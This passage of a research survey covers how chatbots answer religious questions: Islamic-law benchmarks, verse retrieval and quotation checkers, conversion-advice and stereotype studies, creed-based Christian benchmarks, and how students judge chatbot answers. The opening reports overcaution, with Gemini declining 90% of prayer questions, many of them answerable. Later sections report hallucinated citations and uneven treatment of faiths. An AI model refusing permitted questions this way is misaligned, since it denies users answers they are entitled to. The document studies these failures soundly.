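Gemini, by contrast, declined 90% of the questions when given the milder warning in Arabic, and got about 9% right and 1% wrong. It must have declined some questions it could have answered correctly, because it got 26% fully right without a warning. Someone who wants to know how to pray would soon give up on such a chatbot and might turn to a less careful one.

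The caution also depended more on the language and wording than on the difficulty of the question. In English, the stronger warning made Fanar decline less often (4%, down from 25%), and 54% of its responses were wrong. These percentages are imprecise because there were only 48 questions in each language, but refusals still fell from about 12 to two when the warning was meant to increase them.

All the models had fewer fully right answers in Arabic than in English, even though the source was in Arabic. For GPT-4o, most of the drop was a shift to partly right answers, and its share of wrong answers rose only from 17% to 19%. Some of the partly right answers may have been fine, because the grading could mark an answer down for adding relevant information.

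GPT-4o's English answers were fully right for 56% of Hanafi rulings and 37% of Maliki ones. Atif and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o did better on Hanafi rulings because there is more Hanafi material online. Another possible reason is that the Hanafi answer key is more accurate, since the researchers knew that school best and corrected several of its entries. GPT-4o also drafted and translated the questions and answers it was later tested on, which could have favoured it even though people reviewed this work and two human graders checked a sample of the marking.

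Both of these tests cover only Sunni law. *IslamicLegalBench* (Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) also covers three Shia schools, and tested nine models without web retrieval on 718 tasks from 38 legal texts. The best model was correct 68% of the time and hallucinated 21% of the time. Several models were correct less than 35% of the time.

The models did better on tasks that experts rate as complex, such as applying a principle to a new case, than on moderately hard ones, such as listing the conditions for a valid contract. Elmahjub and colleagues think this is because a list has to match the text, while a long argument can succeed by being generally plausible. If so, users should check the most impressive answers most carefully.

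The models also tended to accept false premises in questions. For example, a user who asks how Malikis perform the funeral prayer for someone who died abroad wrongly assumes that they do. Six of the nine models accepted more than 40% of such premises, and the worst accepted 86%. Showing the models sample questions and answers first, a common way of improving results, made them slightly more likely to do so.

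### Looking the text up

Chatbots quote verses most reliably when software supplies the text instead of the model. In the system built by Alghifari and colleagues, the model turns the user's request into a database query, and the software returns the stored verse. In early tests, small models that could hardly quote a verse unaided reached over 95% accuracy with this system.

That works when the user wants a particular verse. It helps less when the chatbot has to work out which text answers the question, as Bhatia, Mubarak and colleagues (2026) found in *From RAG to Agentic RAG for Faithful Islamic Question Answering*. They tested models on 3,810 short open questions, with and without access to the Quran.

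| Set-up for the model Fanar-2-27B | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No retrieval | 48.7% |
| One search, which returns five verses | 51.5% |
| Repeated searches, in which the model can read verses and search again | 57.3% |

Repeated searching helped a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, with a question about when the dawn prayer begins. After a single search, it answered "dawn, i.e., sunrise", which is wrong because the prayer's time ends at sunrise. Anyone who timed a fast by that answer would also stop eating too late. With repeated searches, the model found a relevant verse and correctly answered "true dawn", the first light along the horizon.

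Even the best set-up got more than 40% of the questions wrong. One reason is that the model could search only the Quran, but over a quarter of the questions were about inheritance law and many others covered topics that jurists settle using hadiths and legal texts. The grading was also imperfect, since the model judge agreed with people on only 79% of a sample.

Fanar-Sadiq uses a wider range of verified sources and a different tool for each kind of request. It copies verses from a database and calculates inheritance shares and zakat (obligatory almsgiving) with fixed rules. When the schools of Islamic law divide an estate differently, it gives both the Hanafi division and the majority one instead of blending them into one ruling.

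On the questions written by Bhatia and colleagues, Fanar-Sadiq got 65.4% right, compared with 56.6% for Gemini 3 Pro and 51.2% for GPT-5. On 2,000 questions about Islamic law and finance, Fanar-Sadiq got 65.1% right and Gemini 3 Pro got 67.0%. So its verified sources helped substantially on the first test but gave it no advantage over the best general chatbot on the second.

The chatbot scored 72% on the multiple-choice inheritance test, well below Gemini's 94.5%, even though it has a calculator. Abbas and colleagues suggest that it may have worked out the right shares and then picked the wrong option. The component that chooses a tool for each request is another weak point, as it was right about 90% of the time. Users liked 77% of the answers they rated, but people who ask a religious question because they don't know the answer can't easily judge whether the response is right.

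Giving a general-purpose chatbot the relevant religious texts does not ensure that it reports them accurately. In *Generative AI for Islamic Texts*, El Ganadi, Aftar and colleagues (2025) found that customised versions of ChatGPT designed to draw on the Quran or a major hadith collection still hallucinated and gave wrong references.

### Checking quotations automatically

Software can also check quotations after the chatbot writes them. Mubarak and colleagues invited teams to build programs that find the quotations in an answer, judge whether they are correct and fix the wrong ones. The table compares the best result at each step with a trivial strategy.

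| Step | Best score | Score for a trivial strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Find the quotations | 90.1% | 36.2% (assume there are none) |
| Judge whether they are correct | 89.8% | 70.0% (assume all are correct) |
| Repair the wrong ones | 68.2% | 67.5% (assume none can be repaired) |

The programs were good at detecting bad quotations but could rarely correct them, partly because most of these quotations had no real original. A chatbot could still use such a program to delete any quotation that fails the check, instead of guessing at a correction.

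Letting the checker decline to answer also helps. In *When the Model Shouldn't Cite*, Rushdi, Khan and Akengin ran several models on the repair task and withheld an answer when the models disagreed. The system was right on 94% of the cases it answered, but it declined 44% of all cases, which a scholar would have to handle. These figures come from a small development set.

A checker doesn't need a language model. The voice app described in *Muslim* (2026) compares a recited verse with the text by fixed rules, and it got 122 of 124 test cases right. In both failures, a single wrong word turned the verse into an exact match for a different one. About one verse in six shares its first four words with another, so instead of guessing the verse, the app asks the person to keep reciting.

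Quotation checkers can't determine whether a verse supports the claim next to it. A chatbot could quote and number Quran 2:256 correctly but attach a ruling that no school has drawn from it. Bhatia and colleagues warn of "citation laundering", in which real references make an unsupported answer look respectable. A user who finds that the verse is genuine may then trust the ruling more.

### Reporting a ruling and giving one

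Atif and colleagues distinguish a ruling, which is a school's established position, from a fatwa, which is a scholar's answer to a particular person's situation. A chatbot can report a ruling correctly without being fit to issue a fatwa. A fatwa about a divorce may depend on exactly what the husband said, so a scholar would ask before answering. For the same reason, Atif and colleagues argue that in complicated matters such as finance, a competent system should notice what information is missing and ask for it, rather than simply decline to answer.

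The Islamic tradition has long-standing views on who may answer religious questions. Jurists have a saying that whoever says "I don't know" has gathered half of knowledge. According to a well-known hadith, a jurist who makes a sincere effort and gets the answer wrong is still rewarded. Atif and colleagues mention the argument that working out new rulings is therefore a human activity, because software can imitate the result but not the intention or the effort. This is a reason not to ask a chatbot for a new ruling, but it has much less force when a user just wants to know what the Shafi'i school has taught for centuries, which a printed encyclopedia can also explain.

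The people who build and test these systems advise users to consult scholars. Abbas and colleagues state that Fanar-Sadiq doesn't issue binding fatwas, and they recommend consulting a qualified scholar on personal or high-stakes matters. Abdelaal and colleagues discourage companies from using good test scores to market a chatbot as an authoritative adviser. Some of these researchers work with Islamic scholars, but their advice doesn't carry the authority of a religious body.

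The Vatican's general note on AI, *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), warns that putting a human-made artefact in the place of God is idolatry. Few people do that when they ask a chatbot what the catechism says about usury, but the warning is more relevant to someone who treats the chatbot's answer as the final authority on how to live.

### Beyond Islam

All the tests described so far concern Islam, and the results may not apply to other religions. Bible quotations, for instance, are harder to grade because most people read the Bible in translation. An English quotation that matches no published version could be an invention, a fair paraphrase or a mixture of two translations, so a checker would need to know which translation the chatbot was quoting. The AI Christian Benchmark grades explanations of Christian belief, which is a different skill from quoting accurately.

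A chatbot could easily mislead Jewish users by blending the rulings of different communities. Ashkenazi custom traditionally forbids rice at Passover and Sephardi custom generally permits it, so telling users that rice is "best avoided" would be wrong for both. As with the funeral prayer, the chatbot needs to name the communities and describe what each one does.

In Buddhism, the disagreement extends to which texts count as scripture. The Chinese and Tibetan canons include Mahayana sutras that Theravada Buddhists don't accept as the Buddha's words. A chatbot could quote one of these sutras perfectly and still be wrong to tell a Theravada Buddhist that the Buddha said it. Hindu texts vary in how easy they are to check. The *Bhagavad Gita* is short and has a fairly stable Sanskrit text, so a program could check quotations from it much as it does for the Quran. The *Mahabharata*, the epic that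 contains it, survives in versions that differ by thousands of verses, so a line missing from one edition may be genuine in another.

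## Do chatbots treat religions even-handedly?

A chatbot could quote every scripture correctly and still nudge users toward some religions and away from others. It could also leave religion out of answers where many people would expect it. Researchers have tested for both. Most of them work for religious universities, ministries or companies that serve churches, and their commitments influence which answers they count as good, though that doesn't make their results wrong.

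### Advice on changing religion

*When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (Israelsen, Carty and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models respond the same way to a religious conversion and to its reverse. A simulated user told each model that they had belonged to one group all their life, felt drawn to another, and wanted the model's thoughts.

The test covered 14 groups: Catholics, evangelical and mainline Protestants, Sunni and Shia Muslims, Hindus, Buddhists, Sikhs, Jews, Bahá'ís, Latter-day Saints (Mormons), Jehovah's Witnesses, atheists and agnostics. A user can leave any group for any of the other 13, which gives 182 ordered pairs. Twenty models responded to every pair, for 3,640 responses in all.

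GPT-5.4 scored each response from 1 (strongly discourages the move) to 7 (strongly encourages it), with 4 as neutral. As a check, six people, apparently members of the research group, scored 28 of the responses. They agreed closely with one another, and the model judge was within a point of their consensus in 88% of comparisons. It scored Gemini 3.1 Pro's responses about 0.8 points too high. (The paper's explanation of this gap describes the opposite error, but its published examples match the figure.)

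Israelsen and colleagues summarise each model with two numbers. For each group r, J is the model's average score when users want to join, and L is its average score when they want to leave. R is the number of groups, and Σ means the sum over them.

Supportiveness = (1/R) × Σ (J + L − 8)

Asymmetry = (1/R) × Σ |J − L|

The 8 is twice the neutral score. The table shows invented scores for the six possible conversions among three faiths.

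| User's current faith | Wants to join A | Wants to join B | Wants to join C | Average for leaving (L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 6 | – | 5 | 5.5 |
| C | 6 | 4 | – | 5 |
| **Average for joining (J)** | 6 | 3.5 | 4 | |

For faith A, J + L − 8 is 6 + 3 − 8 = 1. It is also 1 for B and C, so supportiveness is 1 and the model tends to encourage conversions. The average score is 4.5, only half a point above neutral. The formula doubles that half point because it counts each response twice, once for the faith the user would join and once for the faith they would leave.

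The differences between J and L are 3 for A, −2 for B and −1 for C. The asymmetry is their average ignoring the signs, which is 2. A model that scored 6 on every conversion would have a supportiveness of 4 and an asymmetry of 0. Israelsen and colleagues consider it coherent for a model to support every conversion or to discourage every conversion.

The signed differences always add up to zero, because every response about joining one faith is also about leaving another. So if a model favours some faiths, others must appear disfavoured, even if no response contains any criticism of them.

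On average, the models favoured Catholics, Bahá'ís and Sikhs, and disfavoured Jehovah's Witnesses, atheists and agnostics. All 20 models favoured Catholics and all 20 disfavoured Jehovah's Witnesses. This is stronger evidence of uneven treatment than the finding that every model had some asymmetry, because asymmetry is calculated without regard to sign, so random variation alone would push it above zero.

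Atheists and Jehovah's Witnesses ranked low for different reasons. The models warned people about becoming Jehovah's Witnesses. They were fairly supportive of people becoming atheists, but even more supportive of atheists leaving atheism. The odds that a model encouraged joining were 67% lower for Jehovah's Witnesses than for Catholics, and 17% lower for atheists. The odds that it encouraged leaving were 58% higher for Jehovah's Witnesses than for Catholics, and 103% higher for atheists.

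Individual chatbots can differ widely from these averages. For nine of the 14 groups, the models didn't broadly agree on whether to favour joining or leaving. Buddhism's average was close to balanced only because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 strongly favoured it while GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and two Chinese models strongly disfavoured it. Anthropic's models discouraged conversions on average, and all the others encouraged them.

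Grok 4.20 had by far the highest asymmetry. It told a Catholic drawn to Buddhism that "you don't need to abandon Catholicism" to meditate and warned against "spiritual tourism", but it told a Buddhist drawn to Catholicism that the feeling might be "what Christians call grace". The judge gave the first response a 2 and the second a 7.

### When is uneven advice unfair?

Israelsen and colleagues don't call their result bias, because religions differ in ways that matter to someone thinking of joining. Some demand more of their members, and some don't accept converts at all. Rabbis traditionally discourage would-be converts at first, for example, so a chatbot that urges caution about converting to Judaism may just be describing what the person will encounter.

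Others involved in the project describe the result less carefully. The study comes from the Consortium for Evaluating Faith and Ethics in AI (CEFE-AI), a group of researchers at Brigham Young University (Latter-day Saint), Baylor (Baptist), Notre Dame (Catholic) and Yeshiva (Jewish). CEFE-AI (2026) calls the same result "consistent bias" in its presentation slides. David Wingate, the consortium's academic lead, also called it a form of bias in an interview with Sinai and Synapses, a religion and science organisation. He argued that anyone could list grievances against any religion, so a model should be equally cautious about every conversion or equally supportive of every one.

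Grok's advice on Buddhism and Catholicism seems uneven. Moving from either religion to the other crosses the same doctrinal gap, so it is hard to see why only one direction should count as spiritual tourism.

The argument is weaker for Jehovah's Witnesses. Claude Sonnet 4.6 told a Jewish user who was drawn to them that former members report serious psychological harm from leaving. Jehovah's Witnesses generally limit contact with people they have expelled, and someone about to join would probably want to know that. A chatbot that treated every conversion alike would have to either drop this warning or give equally serious ones about groups that don't limit contact in this way.

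Israelsen and colleagues scored only how encouraging each response was, so their data can't separate useful warnings from prejudice. A better test would check whether the warnings are accurate and whether models give the same warnings about other groups with similar practices.

The tests also used one kind of question, which gave no information about the user except their religion. In a smaller test with three models and four groups, changing the wording moved the scores somewhat but left the groups in roughly the same positions. Nobody has measured whether such answers affect anyone's decision to convert.

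Wingate guesses that the cause is the large amount of hostile writing about Jehovah's Witnesses on the web. He told Sinai and Synapses that developers worked to remove early models' hostility to Muslims and Jews, but that probably nobody checked how models treated this smaller group. Israelsen and colleagues put more weight on the later stages of training, because models trained on broadly similar text gave quite different advice. The two explanations could both be true, since hostile text would affect a model's answers most where later training hadn't corrected for it.

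### Older stereotypes about Muslims

GPT-3, an OpenAI model that predates ChatGPT, was strongly biased against Muslims. Israelsen and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which researchers gave the model the start of a sentence about Muslims. It completed the sentence with something violent 66% of the time, compared with 5% to 15% for other religious groups.

Later training reduced the problem but did not remove it. Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney (2023), in *Muslim-Violence Bias Persists in Debiased GPT Models*, found few violent continuations and only a weak anti-Muslim bias in InstructGPT, a successor OpenAI trained to avoid toxic output. But when they used common names associated with each religion, violent continuations became several times more frequent, and the bias against Muslims reappeared. The later ChatGPT was much more biased than InstructGPT, with or without names.

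More recent tests suggest that stereotypes remain in the stories and debates that models write. *Surfacing Subtle Stereotypes* (2025) reports that in debates about terrorism, models gave Arabs the stereotyped role over 80% of the time in 27 of 28 combinations of model and language. That result concerns an ethnic group, not a religion, and many Arabs are Christians. *When Personalization Becomes Bias* (2026) reviews research on religion itself, including a study in which models often framed Islam negatively and Hinduism positively. In another study it reviews, models simulated debates between Christians, Hindus, Muslims and Jews, and the Christians won more than their share in Arabic, English and Russian.

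A stereotype about a religious group may have little to do with religion. *StereoTales* (2026) found that the harmful traits models attached to Christians mostly concerned poverty and lack of education. The kind of person the models associated with the word "Christian" also changed with the language of the prompt.

In the conversion test, by contrast, results for both Muslim groups were close to balanced on average. Models may have learned to advise a Muslim user politely while still drawing on old stereotypes when they invent a Muslim character, which a test of advice alone would miss.

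### When religion never comes up

A chatbot can treat all religions alike by mentioning none of them. Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026), in *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, argue that leaving religion out can also be a bias if it is relevant to the question. They asked 27 models 150 everyday ethical and personal questions on subjects such as grief, marriage, addiction and honesty. None of the questions mentioned religion, and most came from real conversations with ChatGPT.

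Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the answers by a deliberately low standard. Any mention of a religion, a religious practice such as prayer, or a religious leader such as an imam earned full credit, whether or not the advice was any good. CEFE-AI's slides include a long answer about happiness that got full marks for a reference to Buddhism. Strict grading therefore can't explain the low average score of 0.084, which means that only about one answer in 12 mentioned religion at all.

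For comparison, the researchers surveyed 1,125 US adults. Each rated ten questions from a larger pool on whether they would expect an answer to mention religion. Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026) and Deseret News' *studies find religious bias in ai models* (2026) report the results by topic.

| Topic | People who expected religion in an answer | Model answers that mentioned it |
|---|---|---|
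| Grief and loss | 59% | 16% |
| Family, parenting and forgiveness | 55% | 10% |
| Existential questions | 53% | 3% |
| Personal ethics, such as lying to friends | 45% | 5% |

These gaps are large partly because the researchers started with 343 questions and kept only the 150 where the models' answers differed most from people's expectations. This is a reasonable way to build a hard test for future models, but the scores don't measure how often chatbots mention religion in ordinary conversations about grief or ethics.

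The selection may also explain a contradiction in the paper. According to its summary, models bring up religion more readily for abstract questions about death and meaning than for practical problems such as grief. The results in the table suggest the opposite. If models often mention religion when people ask about death, many of those questions would have matched expectations and dropped out of the final 150.

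The full set of 343 questions provides better evidence. Models generally left religion out here too, and how strongly people expected it was only weakly correlated with whether models mentioned it (0.257). But this set wasn't typical either, because the researchers had a language model filter more than a million candidate questions and told it to keep only those where religion would very likely belong in a good answer.

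The survey also asked people to imagine a question coming up "between two ordinary people", not with a chatbot. Someone might expect a friend to mention God but not want a chatbot to. The average rating was around 3 on a five-point scale, or "maybe", which is consistent with a chatbot mentioning religion now and then.

Some of the gradings are odd. One of the 150 questions is "How old is the universe?", and the paper presents "about 13.8 billion years" as an example of an answer that omits religion. Most people would call it a correct answer to a factual question. The paper also presents GPT-5.4's reply to a user who regrets past mistakes as an example of an answer that omits religion, although the reply suggests talking to a "spiritual advisor".

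The choice of contributors also matters. Latter-day Saint materials supplied 26 of the 150 questions, while the other faith-based contributors, who were Protestant, Catholic and Jewish, supplied 15 in total. No Muslim, Hindu or Buddhist organisation supplied any. According to Sinai and Synapses, the idea for the consortium came from the Latter-day Saint church. The consortium states that it isn't trying to convert anyone, and its low bar for credit supports this, since mentioning Islam earns as much credit as mentioning Mormonism.

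Despite these weaknesses, the study shows that the models often told people in distress to see a friend or a therapist and seldom suggested a priest or a rabbi. That leaves out an obvious source of help for a believer. Wingate also argues that chatbots can make people more isolated, and that referring them to a congregation would put them in touch with other people. But an atheist who has just lost a parent might then get unwanted advice to pray. Chatbots could avoid most of that risk by ending with a sentence that offers to discuss religious perspectives, as Wingate suggests.

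### Grading against a creed

Two other benchmarks test whether chatbots' answers agree with Christianity. The Gospel Coalition, an American evangelical organisation, published one of them, Graham's *AI Christian Benchmark*, in September 2025. Seven Christian scholars graded seven chatbots on seven common questions, including "Who is Jesus?" and "Does God exist?" A score of 65 or more means that the answers broadly reflect the Nicene Creed, a fourth-century statement of belief that most churches share. A score of 80 or more means that they reflect the organisation's own founding documents and historic Protestant confessions.

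| Chatbot | Score out of 100 | How the benchmark describes its answers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 64 | Guide readers toward Christianity |
| Perplexity | 64 | Guide readers toward Christianity |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61 | Present "all sides" |
| GPT-4o | 59 | Present "all sides" |
| Grok 4 | 52 | Guide readers away from Christianity |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 50 | Guide readers away from Christianity |
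| Llama 3.7 | 40 | Guide readers away from Christianity |

No chatbot averaged 65, the benchmark's threshold for matching the Nicene Creed, though the top two came close. The descriptions in the last column are also a matter of judgement. Later slides on the G20 Interfaith Forum site list two chatbots as guiding readers away and three as presenting all sides.

The chatbots did best on "What is the gospel?", averaging 66, while no other question averaged more than 57. This is probably because the question asks what Christians teach, which a chatbot can explain in full without endorsing it, whereas fully answering "Does God exist?" requires taking a position.

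The other benchmark comes from Gloo (2025), an American technology company that serves churches and ministries. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing* (Skytland, Parsons and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. Twenty models answered 807 questions about seven areas of life, such as health, money and faith. Model judges graded the answers twice, first by a general rubric meant to suit people of many worldviews and then by a Christian rubric that rewards biblical grounding.

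Models scored an average of 78 on the general rubric and 61 on the Christian one. The gap was much wider for faith (79 versus 48) than for health (80 versus 75). Skytland and colleagues conclude that models default to "Procedural Secularism", meaning they avoid theological claims, put individual choice first and use therapeutic language.

This fairly describes many chatbot answers, but the 17-point drop is weaker evidence for it than it seems. Almost any answer written for a general audience would lose marks under a rubric built for one tradition. Without a Muslim, Buddhist or secular humanist rubric for comparison, we can't tell from the drop whether models neglect Christianity in particular.

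The scores may also be unstable. When Gloo repeated the test with 36 models in June 2026, the gap between the rubrics had narrowed. Gloo's *Flourishing AI Initiative Insights Report* (2026) cautions that the narrowing may reflect which models Gloo tested, and lists GPT-5.2 among the newcomers with small gaps. But GPT-5.2 was also in the December test, and its Christian score rose from 66 then to 78 in June, a bigger change than the gap between most of the models.

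Both sponsors are open about their aims. The Gospel Coalition hopes better technology will help advance the gospel. Gloo also has a commercial interest, because it develops AI models tuned to a Christian worldview. At the launch, it announced that these models beat others by more than 30 points on faith.

### Why a good answer can fail

Grading an answer against a creed means checking whether it agrees with a fixed set of beliefs, while grading for balance means checking whether it treats people with different beliefs fairly. "Jesus is the Son of God" agrees with the Nicene Creed, but it isn't balanced. "Christians believe that Jesus is the Son of God, and Muslims believe that he was a prophet" is balanced, but a grader who wanted either the creed or Islamic teaching affirmed would mark it down.

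The same thing happens with practical advice. Skytland and colleagues give two answers to a user struggling to forgive a close friend. The table has shortened versions of both, plus an invented third answer. The first two answers' verdicts on Gloo's Christian rubric come from the paper. All other verdicts are inferred from how each test works.

| Answer | Suits users of any religion or none? | Gloo's Christian rubric | Wingate and colleagues' omission test |
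|---|---|---|---|
| Forgiving can help you heal. Write about your feelings, see a therapist and take your time. | Yes | Low | No credit |
| Scripture calls us to forgive as God forgave us. Pray about it, and talk to a pastor or counsellor. | No | High | Full credit |
| The first answer, plus an offer to explain what the user's religion, if they have one, teaches about forgiveness. | Yes | Probably low | Full credit |

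The second answer would be excellent for a Christian who had asked for Christian advice. But the user hadn't mentioned any religion, so Hindus and atheists would get the same answer. A church choosing a chatbot for its members has good reason to consult a creed-based score, but for a chatbot that serves everyone, a high score on one religion's creed could be a sign of bias.

### Three ways to answer a question about faith

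AI companies have published little about how their chatbots should handle religion. Wingate and colleagues found almost no mention of it in OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution for Claude, the documents that set out how the companies want their models to behave. They infer that the way chatbots currently treat religion is mostly an accident of training. The Gospel Coalition believes it is deliberate, partly because some chatbots began most of their answers to one question with the same sentence. But models often repeat likely phrases that nobody scripted. General instructions to be neutral could also affect answers about God, even if nobody had religion in mind.

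The Gospel Coalition wants chatbots to answer from within a tradition. A chatbot asked about Christianity would give the answer most Christians would give, then offer to explain other views. It would treat questions about other religions the same way. This suits someone who wants to know what their own religion teaches.

The strongest objection to answering from within the user's tradition is that it gives no guidance when the user is between two. A lifelong Catholic who feels drawn to Buddhism could get a Catholic answer or a Buddhist one, when what they want is help choosing between the traditions. In the conversion study, DeepSeek Chat v3.1 told an agnostic drawn to the Latter-day Saints that "we believe in continuing revelation", answering from within a tradition the user hadn't joined. The Gospel Coalition itself worries that people may take a personalised answer as objective when it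 only reflects their own views.

Another approach is to describe what each tradition believes, as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly did in the Gospel Coalition's test. The user can then see where the traditions disagree and decide what to believe. The Gospel Coalition complains that this makes Christianity look like one option among many, but Christianity is one option among many for a user who hasn't chosen a religion.

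A stronger objection is that a survey of beliefs often doesn't help with the user's problem. A widow who asks whether she will see her husband again may not want five religions' views on the afterlife. A survey can also present an established fact as a matter of belief. Llama told users that Jesus's existence is a matter of "ongoing debate". Historians generally agree that he existed, so the answer fails by almost any standard, Christian or secular.

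A chatbot could instead rely only on historical evidence. This would have corrected Llama's mistake, and it gives everyone the same answer whatever they believe. But historical evidence can't answer questions such as why God allows suffering. The approach also isn't neutral about miracles. Historians normally explain events by natural causes, so they could hardly conclude that God raised someone from the dead, even if it had happened. If a chatbot reports a lack of historical evidence for the resurrection without explaining this, it presents a limit of the method as an argument against the belief.

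A chatbot can also combine these approaches in a single answer. If a user asks whether Jesus rose from the dead, it could explain that historians generally agree that he was crucified and that his followers soon came to believe they had seen him alive. It could add that Christians believe God raised him, that most Muslims believe he was never crucified, and that historical methods can't settle whether a miracle took place. It could then offer to explain the arguments for or against the resurrection. The Gospel Coalition's graders would probably still mark this answer down because it doesn't affirm the resurrection, and some atheists would object that it treats a miracle as a real possibility.

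## How do young people judge whether an answer is right?

Users benefit little from a careful answer if they can't tell it from a careless one. Young people are often still learning the subjects they ask about, so they have less knowledge to check an answer against. Many experiments on how well they judge chatbots' answers use questions about science, statistics or programming, where researchers can easily tell which answers are right. Applying the results to religion, politics and history therefore takes some inference.

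### How to measure calibrated trust

Users can make mistakes by accepting wrong answers (over-reliance) or rejecting right ones (under-reliance). Measuring calibrated trust therefore requires both the share of right answers that users accept and the share of wrong answers they reject.

Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right. The table compares four invented users.

| User | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers rejected (of 20) | Correct decisions (of 100) | Wrong answers among those accepted |
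|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 80 | 0 | 80 | 20 of 100 |
| Accepts 90% of everything | 72 | 2 | 74 | 18 of 90 |
| Can tell them apart | 72 | 16 | 88 | 4 of 76 |
| Can tell them apart but is very cautious | 56 | 18 | 74 | 2 of 58 |

The user who accepts 90% of both right and wrong answers rejects ten out of 100, but does no better than someone who rejects ten at random. A fifth of the answers this user accepts are wrong, the same share as in the chatbot's full output. The user who can tell right answers from wrong ones accepts just as many right answers, but only four wrong ones instead of 18.

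The number of correct decisions can hide this difference. The very cautious user and the user who accepts 90% of all answers each make 74 correct decisions, fewer than someone who believes every answer. Believing everything leads to many correct decisions when a chatbot is usually right. Surveys that measure only how much people trust chatbots are even less informative, because they don't show whether people trust the right answers.

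Psychologists often combine the two rates into one score, called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(share of right answers accepted) − z(share of wrong answers accepted)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes about 1.28 and 20% becomes about −0.84. The user who accepts 90% of all answers, right or wrong, scores 1.28 − 1.28 = 0. The user who can tell right answers from wrong ones accepts 90% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones, and scores 1.28 + 0.84 = 2.12.

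Other researchers ask people how sure they are that an answer is right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) uses two measures based on these ratings. One is calibration error, the average gap between people's confidence and the share of answers that are right. For example, a user might feel 90% sure of 60 answers, of which 54 are right, and 50% sure of another 40, of which 26 are right. The gaps are zero and 15 points (65% minus 50%), so the calibration error is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 15 = 6 points.

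The other measure, AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer got a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect judgement gives 1. Both measures are necessary because someone who felt 80% sure of every answer in the example would have no calibration error, but could not tell which 20 answers were wrong.

### Can pupils and students tell good answers from bad?

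*The Illusion of Understanding* (Abdelghani, Murayama and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which 63 French pupils aged 14 and 15 explored six science problems with ChatGPT. The pupils rated every answer they received, accepting 75.9% of those the researchers considered good and 71.4% of those considered poor. Their average d′, a measure of how well they distinguished good answers from poor ones, was 0.07, no better than guessing.

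The poor answers were vague or superficial, but not necessarily false. The researchers also counted the middle rating as acceptance, even though it described an answer as general or incomplete. Pupils who gave this rating to a vague answer were right, so the 71.4% overstates how often pupils were fooled. Still, they were hardly more likely to dismiss a poor answer than a good one. Only 14 of the 63 pupils asked any follow-up questions.

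Older students with some training in the subject did better. In *Unreflected Acceptance* (2023), 27 students with a physics background at two German universities used ChatGPT to work on four hard problems. They accepted 91% of the right answers and 57% of the wrong ones, a d′ of about 1.2. These rates seem to leave out neutral ratings, which made up 29% of the total, so the students may have doubted more of the wrong answers than the 57% suggests.

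The harm such judgement does depends on how often the chatbot is right. If it is right 80 times in 100, a user with these acceptance rates would accept about 73 right answers and 11 wrong ones, so roughly one accepted answer in seven would be wrong. But physicists judged only about 22% of ChatGPT's answers in the study correct. At that rate, the same user would accept about 20 right answers and 44 wrong ones, so more than two-thirds of the accepted answers would be wrong. A user whose judgement is good enough for well-covered subjects could therefore be badly misled about an obscure massacre or a local candidate.

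Both studies used GPT-3.5. Current models would get far more of these problems right, but students may be no better at spotting the errors that remain.

Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025) describes a more recent experiment, in which Tiffany Li and colleagues built a statistics tutor chatbot with deliberate factual errors and tested it on 177 college students and adult learners. Participants could consult an online textbook and search engines, and earned a small bonus for reporting problems, but they had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error.

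When participants encountered errors, they got 25–30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60–66% in a group whose tutor made none. The lower scores suggest that many participants believed the errors, though failing to press a report button doesn't prove that someone did. The full paper, *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, describes the study as a quasi-experiment, a design without full random assignment, so differences between the groups may explain part of the gap.

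Knowing the subject usually helps young people judge whether an answer is right. *How do physics students evaluate artificial intelligence responses on comprehension questions?* (2023) reports on 102 university students who compared flawed ChatGPT answers with a correct solution. The better they said they knew a topic, the more clearly they preferred the correct solution. On fluid dynamics, which most hadn't studied, they rated one flawed answer as highly as the correct one. The 19 high-school students in *Generative AI as a lab partner* (2024) also needed to understand the physics to judge whether they could trust ChatGPT.

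The French pupils showed the opposite pattern, in that those who felt more confident about a topic were worse at judging the answers. This may be because university students have a better idea of what they know than 14-year-olds do. Mistaking confidence for knowledge could be a bigger problem in politics and religion, where people can feel well informed simply because they have strong views.

Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2026), in *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models*, showed 1,485 US adults a simulated chatbot's answers about cooking, travel, careers and health. Those aged 18 to 26 trusted the system less than older adults did and rated its answers as less accurate. The ratings alone don't establish whether the younger adults had better judgement or were too doubtful, because that depends on how accurate the answers were.

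### What children think makes a chatbot trustworthy

Researchers can also learn what children look for in a chatbot by asking them to build one. For *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots*, Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues (2026) ran workshops in which 115 learners aged about 8 to 18 made 119 chatbots. The learners chose each chatbot's purpose, personality and rules, and set sliders from 1 (low) to 3 (high). The confidence slider controlled how certain the chatbot sounded, and the transparency slider how openly it explained its reasoning and limits.

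| Age group | Chatbots | Average confidence setting | Average transparency setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7–9 | 44 | 2.68 | 2.18 |
| 10–13 | 58 | 2.62 | 2.28 |
| 14–18 | 17 | 2.29 | 2.59 |

The two younger groups preferred a chatbot that sounded confident, while the oldest group preferred one that explained its limits. The groups attended programmes with different lessons, and the oldest group made only 17 chatbots, so age may not explain the difference.

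Some of the 10-to-13-year-olds wanted their chatbots to be unreliable. Of the 34 hobby chatbots they made, five were built to give wrong answers and another five gave nonsense or off-topic ones. One child described a pair of chatbots, one of them designed to be wrong, as "pretty trustworthy, because they both do what they're meant to do pretty well".

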